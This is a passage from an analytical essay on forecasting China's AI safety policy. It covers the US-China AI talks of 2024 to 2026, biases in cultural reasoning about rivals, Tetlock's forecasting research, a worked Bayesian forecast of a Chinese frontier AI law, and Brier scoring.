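| China accepts more risk | Mixed | Wrong about chatbots and cars, untested on frontier models | Few published tests until autumn 2026, then more caution |
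| Chinese philosophy makes officials calm | Fits the dismissal of American warnings, but not the frameworks or *Qiushi* | Fits the lack of binding frontier rules, as other explanations do | Doesn't fit the changes of late 2026 |
| Love of control makes China cautious | Right | Right about political content, not yet about loss of control | Developers had other reasons |

The last forecast matched events best, but the Chinese government's interest in staying in power would lead to the same choices and also explains why the strictest rules concern speech. Thorbecke also published the forecast after nearly all of these events, so it has not yet been properly tested.

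### Summits and talks

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks on AI. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. The meeting made little progress, as the choice of delegates might have suggested.

Official talks then stopped for two years. They resumed after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue (AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* connects the renewed interest to Mythos, which had changed expectations of what frontier models could do. But Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warned before the next summit that earlier talks had turned into airings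 of grievances or collapsed over unrelated issues.

Beijing's refusal to slow down in September 2026 is weaker evidence of strategic culture's influence than it appears, because any country that is behind would object to the terms Dario Amodei had proposed, whatever its culture. He wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China, according to a Reuters report cited in another Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set AI standards. Nobody has yet tested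 how it would respond to a slowdown on equal terms.

Trump rejected a slowdown too, and on AI the September summit produced only the dialogue and the channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' accounts of these differed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), from China's state news agency, still called it "artificial intelligence". It was unclear what would count as an incident, or what each side would have to tell the other.

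Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official summary included one line on AI, about preventing its security risks and keeping it under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without explaining them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions. So far these are only statements, including the one about military actions, which sounds the most specific.

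Before one of the year's summits, McGuire forecast in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing wouldn't negotiate in good faith on AI safety. The talks' vague results seem to support this, but they don't show which side was at fault, and good faith is hard to observe. It would be easier to check whom Beijing sends to the next round. Sending technical staff from TC260 or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has its own framework for frontier risks, would suggest that China wanted to discuss AI's dangers. So would promptly reporting a serious Chinese incident through the new channel. A delegation that talked mainly about chips, as China's did in 2024, would support McGuire's forecast.

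### What the shared positions imply

By late 2026 both governments opposed a slowdown, favoured talks, and said that humans must stay in control. Cultural accounts are designed to explain differences, so they explain little about these shared positions and would need a separate reason for each country. The two governments still differ most clearly over what counts as safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese officials use it for political stability as readily as for dangerous machines. Americans have no close equivalent, though a one-party state might well merge the two ideas whatever its language.

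China's record on climate change suggests how its position on AI safety could change. Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers came to believe in the danger of climate change in the late 2000s, and that AI safety must also become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. At the 2009 Copenhagen conference, Beijing resisted the binding limits that rich countries wanted. In 2014 it announced its own target alongside the United States, and in 2020 it promised carbon neutrality by 2060. Chan sees China's effort to move away from its abundant coal as evidence of sincere belief. But clean energy also gave China a huge export industry, and the country has kept building coal plants. AI safety has no comparable industry behind it yet, so the climate record is weaker evidence that China's position will change than that it can.

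If China is expected to refuse to slow down, whether America should still do so depends on what each side would gain by racing alone. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. But he doubts that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage", and notes that nuclear specialists find the idea hard to accept. If racing alone would gain a country less than people assume, the two may be in a different kind of dilemma.

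Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each country, a race between both is worth 2, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 5, each country should race regardless of what it expects from the other. If racing alone is worth only 3, the outcome depends on those expectations, because a country should slow down only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two-thirds. In that case, an American president who put the chance at one-half, perhaps because of something he had read about Chinese culture, would race, and Beijing would have less reason to slow down.

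## When cultural reasoning misleads, and how to build a forecast that uses it

If a president should slow AI down only when the chance of Chinese restraint is above two-thirds, misestimating that chance by 20 percentage points can change American policy. Psychologists and political scientists have documented several errors people make when judging rivals. Most make cultural explanations look better than they are, but cultural knowledge helps correct an opposite error.

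### Character for them, circumstances for us

In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris published experiments in which American students read essays about Fidel Castro and judged what each writer really thought of him. The students rated the writers of pro-Castro essays as more favourable to him even when they knew an instructor had assigned the writer's position. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and give too little weight to their situation. People make this error partly because they can see the act but not the pressure behind it. They feel the pressures on themselves, so they readily explain their own acts by circumstances.

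The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that governments do something similar. When a rival does what leaders want, they tend to credit their own policy, and when it does something unwelcome, they blame forces inside the rival country. Jonathan Mercer built a theory on this asymmetry in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War. He argued that observers see an adversary that stands firm as resolute by nature, but assume that one that backs down had no choice. Adversaries can therefore earn a reputation for resolve but rarely lose one. Later statistical work found that states that back down are challenged more often, so Mercer's rule is probably too strong. Still, the asymmetry he described is easy to find in writing about AI.

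An American who follows Mercer's pattern will attribute China's refusal to slow down to Chinese tradition, and its agreement to report incidents to American pressure, so no Chinese decision can count against the belief about tradition. A simple check is to write the same explanation with the countries swapped. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) in effect does this. It explains both countries' behavior without needing a theory of national character, because Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears that it would fall further behind.

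The habit of explaining behavior by character rather than circumstances may vary between cultures. In 1994 Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared how an American and a Chinese-language newspaper covered the same two mass murders in the United States. The American reporters wrote more about the killers' personalities, and the Chinese reporters wrote more about their circumstances. If that difference holds generally, American forecasters are especially likely to overuse cultural explanations.

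### One mind, one text, one silence

Jervis also proposed that people see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. Outsiders see the decision but not the argument that preceded it, and a single plan is a simpler explanation than a compromise. An account of "China's view" of an AI law, for example, would have to include at least two opposing views. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily (*把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, 2026) that legislation should put innovation and development first. According to AI Safety in China, another senior legal scholar wanted a law quickly and argued that the central government should have the power to pause development.

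A long tradition nearly always contains a text that fits a given outcome, so choosing the text after the outcome is a logical error more than a psychological one. The analyst usually doesn't feel dishonest, because the fitting proverb comes to mind first once they know the outcome.

People who take official rhetoric for belief make the same mistake as readers in the Castro experiment, who inferred a writer's sincere attitude from an essay even when they knew it had been assigned. A ministry spokesman's speech is also assigned, and readers infer sincerity from it even when they know who assigned it. But dismissing everything officials say is also a mistake. Public promises can be informative when breaking them would hurt the speaker, or when the speaker could have said something easier.

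People also read too much into silence. Silence is evidence that something isn't happening only to the extent that someone would have spoken if it were. Suppose a developer working on self-improving AI would announce it 30% of the time, and a developer not working on it never would. Silence is then 0.7 times as likely from the first developer as from the second, so an analyst who began with a 50% estimate that a developer was doing this work should lower that estimate only to 41%.

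The 30% may even be too high for China. In September 2025 a state-backed laboratory, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, published a system that fed records of its own work back into training and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian points out that the institute never mentioned recursive self-improvement, the American term for AI that builds better AI. It described the work in the language of the government's AI+ policy, which makes sense for a laboratory that wants state money. Thompson notes that other Chinese researchers write about "L5" AI, meaning AI that could govern its own improvement.

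Silence about safety needs the same care. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the LessWrong forum, puts the chance that DeepSeek secretly runs state-of-the-art tests for dangerous abilities at less than one in five, and objects to the secrecy even if it does. That seems reasonable, since silence makes testing less likely but doesn't rule it out. Analysts can also miss statements about safety by looking in the wrong place. Chinese leaders seldom discuss AI catastrophes in speeches, but the country's official 2025 safety framework proposed keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data, as the Carnegie Endowment reported.

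### Mirror-imaging, the opposite error

An analyst who distrusts talk of national character may assume instead that everyone thinks alike. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, written for CIA analysts, their former colleague Heuer (1999) describes how an analyst who doesn't know how another government reasons fills the gap by asking what the United States would do in its position.

In 1998 American analysts doubted that India's new government would test nuclear weapons, because the resulting sanctions seemed to outweigh the benefits. The governing party had promised in its manifesto to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal, and it tested them within two months of taking office. An official review blamed the failure to predict the tests partly on the assumption that Indian politicians would reason as Americans did.

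The case supports learning how the other country's leaders see their own interests, as Heuer advises. The useful evidence in 1998 was a party programme and the politics behind it, and a study of ancient Indian philosophy wouldn't have helped much. In AI, mirror-imaging leads Americans to expect that any serious developer will talk about AGI as they do, or that Beijing will buy every good chip it is offered. A Chinese analyst could make the same mistake by assuming that when an American company proposes a slowdown, Washington must have told it to.

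Exaggerating a rival's strangeness and ignoring its differences both come from ignorance of the rival's situation. Someone who corrects one error with a general rule ("they think differently" or "people are the same everywhere") will tend to make the other.

| Error | Warning sign | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining rivals by character and one's own side by circumstances | The explanation still works with the countries' names swapped | Both governments refused to slow down in September 2026 |
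| Treating a nation as one mind | "China wants", with no person or agency named | Chinese ministries disagreed over how strict the 2023 chatbot rules should be |
| Choosing the text after the outcome | No record of which texts the analyst considered beforehand | Daoism and General Electric both seem to explain DeepSeek's founder |
| Taking official rhetoric for belief | All the evidence comes from public statements | Pipes took the Soviet doctrine of victory for the leaders' own view |
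| Reading silence as absence | Nobody asks whether the developer would have spoken | MiniMax automated most of its coding without mentioning self-improvement |
| Mirror-imaging | "No rational government would do that" | American analysts expected India not to test in 1998 |

### When to distrust a cultural forecast

Cultural forecasts about safety choices are most likely to mislead under four conditions, and frontier AI meets all of them.

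Strategic culture comes from experience, and no government has experience of losing control of an AI system. So an analyst has to argue by analogy from wars or earlier technologies, and different analogies support different forecasts.

Private developers make many of the decisions about AI. The beliefs of generals and Party officials may not help much in predicting what a start-up founder will do, because the founder has to satisfy investors and may have spent years reading the same research papers as people in San Francisco.

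Incentives change quickly. Chinese developers became more cautious within a few months in 2026, and a forecaster who relied on slow-changing cultural beliefs would have noticed the shift late.

Finally, forecasters may benefit from a particular answer. An American company that wants fewer rules gains if Washington believes that China will never slow down. A Chinese official gains if foreigners believe that Chinese civilisation is naturally harmonious, and a consultant who sells cultural expertise gains if either of them is right. People with an interest in the answer can still be correct, but there are so many plausible cultural stories that they can choose a convenient one without saying anything false, so a forecast deserves more trust when it goes against the forecaster's interest.

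Culture helps more with forecasting when the same institution has faced a similar choice many times, when nobody can quickly learn whether a policy works, and when interests leave several options open. It also helps if private or internal documents recorded the beliefs before the decision. Culture tends to predict the form of a policy better than whether it will happen. Someone who knew the habits of China's internet regulator could have guessed that its list of AI risks would begin with political content, without knowing when the list would appear.

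Cultural reasoning can also help in writing proposals. *War and Misperception* (Jervis 1988) counts misjudging how others will react to one's policies as a form of misperception, and the forecast "China won't slow down" doesn't specify which proposal China would be reacting to. An American negotiator who knows about the encirclement tradition can at least offer a limit that doesn't preserve the American lead and see whether China's answer changes.

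### What Tetlock found about forecasters

The best evidence on political forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Between 1984 and 2003 he collected more than 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Most questions offered three possible outcomes, such as a trend continuing, speeding up or reversing. The experts did worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past. Things they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Specialists did hardly better in their own field than well-informed outsiders.

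The experts' accuracy depended more on how they reasoned than on what they knew. Tetlock called those who explained most events by one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who combined many ideas and changed their minds more readily "foxes". The foxes were more accurate, and the hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own speciality, apparently because they knew enough to construct a convincing story for almost anything. An analyst who explains all Chinese policy by the century of humiliation is a hedgehog, and so is one who explains it all by the supply of chips.

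Extra detail can increase confidence without improving accuracy. Heuer describes an experiment in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted the results of past races from five pieces of information about each horse, then from 10, 20 and 40. On average they were no more accurate with 40 than with five, but they were much more confident. A long account of Chinese history may affect a forecaster in the same way.

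Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament, and he and Barbara Mellers entered a team of thousands of volunteers called the Good Judgment Project. Mellers and colleagues studied 743 of the volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The best forecasters were more open-minded, revised their estimates more often and knew more about politics, so knowledge did help people who used it well.

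The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to training that took less than an hour. Among other things, it taught them to start with a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Trained forecasters scored between 6% and 11% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. Volunteers who reported using comparisons with past events also tended to be more accurate. The experiment tested the whole course, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from base rates alone. Most of the questions also resolved within a year, so the training may help less with forecasts about AI in the 2030s.

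### A forecast, step by step

The method below starts with a base rate and adds culture last, so that a persuasive cultural explanation doesn't determine the initial estimate. The example uses illustrative probabilities to forecast whether China will enact a law covering frontier AI by the end of 2027. The answer could affect American policy. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that binding Chinese rules at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on transparency for frontier developers, might help bring the United States back to negotiations.

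1. **Define a question that will resolve.** "Will China regulate frontier AI?" won't do, because China already has rules that touch it. Even professional questions can leave room for argument. One in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* asked about American legislation that "substantively regulates" AI, which needs a definition of "substantively". A better model is *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a prediction-market question that uses a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. It counts requirements intended to prevent material harm from an AI system's general capabilities or potential for misuse, such as compulsory safety evaluations or incident reports.

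For China, the question could be whether the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, or its Standing Committee will pass a law by 31 December 2027 that places at least one such requirement on developers of frontier models. Ministry rules and published drafts don't count, but an amendment does if it creates a new duty. That condition matters because Beijing often adds AI clauses to existing laws. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law would not have qualified, since AI Safety in China found that it created no new binding obligations for AI developers.

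2. **Find the base rate.** China's legislature publishes a five-year plan that sorts proposed laws by priority. NPC Observer (2023) calculated that the previous two legislatures had reviewed about 75% of top-priority projects and 25% of lower-priority ones. Neither figure can be used directly. They count bills that reached the legislature, whether or not they passed, and they cover five years when only 13 months remain. The current plan also doesn't name an AI law. It mentions AI's "healthy development" in a paragraph that allows extra bills in several broad areas.

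The legislature passes few new laws, only six in 2025 according to Changhao's *Year in Review*. After first reading, the Personal Information Protection Law took 10 months to pass, the Data Security Law 12 and the Cybersecurity Law 17. A law promoting private business took only about four, so the legislature can move quickly when leaders want it to. It can also pass laws that its plans leave out. The five-year plan had dropped a law on activities in Antarctica, but the legislature passed one in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). An illustrative forecast might assume that 20% of comparable proposals become law in the time remaining.

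3. **Identify who decides and what they gain.** The Party leadership can speed up a bill or stop it, while ministries and the legislature's staff shape the contents. In May 2026 the State Council's plan for the year called for faster work on a comprehensive AI law. The legislature's own plan, published the same day, was cooler. It listed AI among preparatory projects, to be reviewed as circumstances allowed. Changhao (2025), in *Chinese Legislature's Preliminary Agenda for 2025*, explains that bills with this status most likely won't be submitted in the year concerned. On 3 November an official from the planning commission again promised faster work, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

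These announcements repeat one policy, so the forecaster should count them once. If such a plan appears in 80% of cases where a law follows in time and 40% of cases where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 2. That ratio may be too high, because the State Council also put a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, and no law followed. Officials have reason to wait because ministry rules are quicker to change. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that a senior NPC official suggested a preference for existing regulations and local trials over an immediate national law. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) describes similar caution about a single approach to all AI. The planning commission would gain more from a law that gives industry clearer rules than from one that strictly limits frontier models.

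4. **Add market and technical limits.** More dangerous models give lawmakers a reason to hurry, and companies that sell to hospitals or banks may welcome legal certainty. Against that, rules written for today's models may soon be out of date, and Chinese developers depend on publishing their weights. The contents matter as much as the timing. Two teams of Chinese legal experts have written model laws with provisions on frontier safety and special requirements for systems above a certain size. Both drafts also contain exemptions for open-source AI. A broad exemption could leave out most of China's leading developers, and the law might then fail the test in step 1. The illustration assumes that these considerations cancel out, which gives a ratio of 1.

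5. **Add culture last, with an explicit ratio.** Suppose someone argues that China has a lasting tradition of state control over new technology, and will therefore legislate. The tradition may be real, but Beijing has exercised control for years through ministry rules. It predicts supervision much better than it predicts a statute. An analyst might expect to find evidence of the tradition in 55% of worlds where a law passes and 50% of worlds where it doesn't, a ratio of 1.1. If the tradition works only by making officials draft a law, then step 3 has already counted it and the ratio should be 1.

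| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Official drafting plan | 2 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Market and technical limits | 1 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Cultural claim | 1.1 | 0.55 | 35% |

The cultural claim moves the forecast by about two points, far less than the choice of base rate does. A forecaster who started at 10% and used the same ratios would finish at 20%. The 20% forecast is probably closer to the truth, because no bill had passed or was scheduled for a vote by early December 2026, and a law has to cover frontier models as well as pass.

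The forecaster should also write down what would change the probability. It should rise well above one-half if the legislature receives a draft with frontier duties by spring 2027, and fall to a few percent if no draft has appeared by September. Personnel changes also deserve attention. The legislature removed the minister of industry and information technology in November 2026, and a successor could have different priorities.

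### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a forecast was from what happened:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who gave an event a 10% chance scores 0.81 if it happens, because (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Someone who gave it 60% scores 0.16. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. Tetlock used Brier's original version, which adds up the errors for all possible outcomes, so his scores for yes-or-no questions are twice as large.

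Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports f. Their expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². This is smallest when f equals p, so exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

On the Metaculus question *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), 136 forecasters together put the probability at 83%. The question resolved yes in May 2024, which gives that forecast a score of (0.83 − 1)², or about 0.03. That is a good score, but one success can't show that the forecasters understood Chinese AI, because someone who gave 99% to every optimistic question about China would have scored even better on this one.

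A forecaster can also use the score to test whether cultural knowledge is useful, by recording two probabilities for each question, one before considering culture and one after. For the AI law these are 33% and 35%. If the law passes, the forecast without culture scores 0.45 and the one with it scores 0.42. If the law doesn't pass, they score 0.11 and 0.12. Such small differences mean nothing on one question, but over several hundred varied questions they would begin to show whether considering culture improves forecasts.

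None of this works if the forecaster reconstructs the forecast afterwards. Before Richard Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the students to remember their answers. For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Knowing the outcome had changed what they remembered, so they weren't necessarily lying.

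A dated written forecast keeps hindsight from changing the prediction, but hindsight can still affect how someone judges the result. If China passes a law in 2027 that mainly subsidises data centres, a person who predicted strict control will be tempted to count it as a correct prediction. Someone else should apply the original definition of strict control. Readers also should not grade a single probability as simply right or wrong, because events with a 35% chance should happen about a third of the time.

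Tetlock's experts made many different excuses for failed forecasts. Some said the event had almost happened, and others said it still would. Few of those he questioned in the mid-1980s had expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, yet both liberals and conservatives soon said the reforms had confirmed their view of the Soviet Union.
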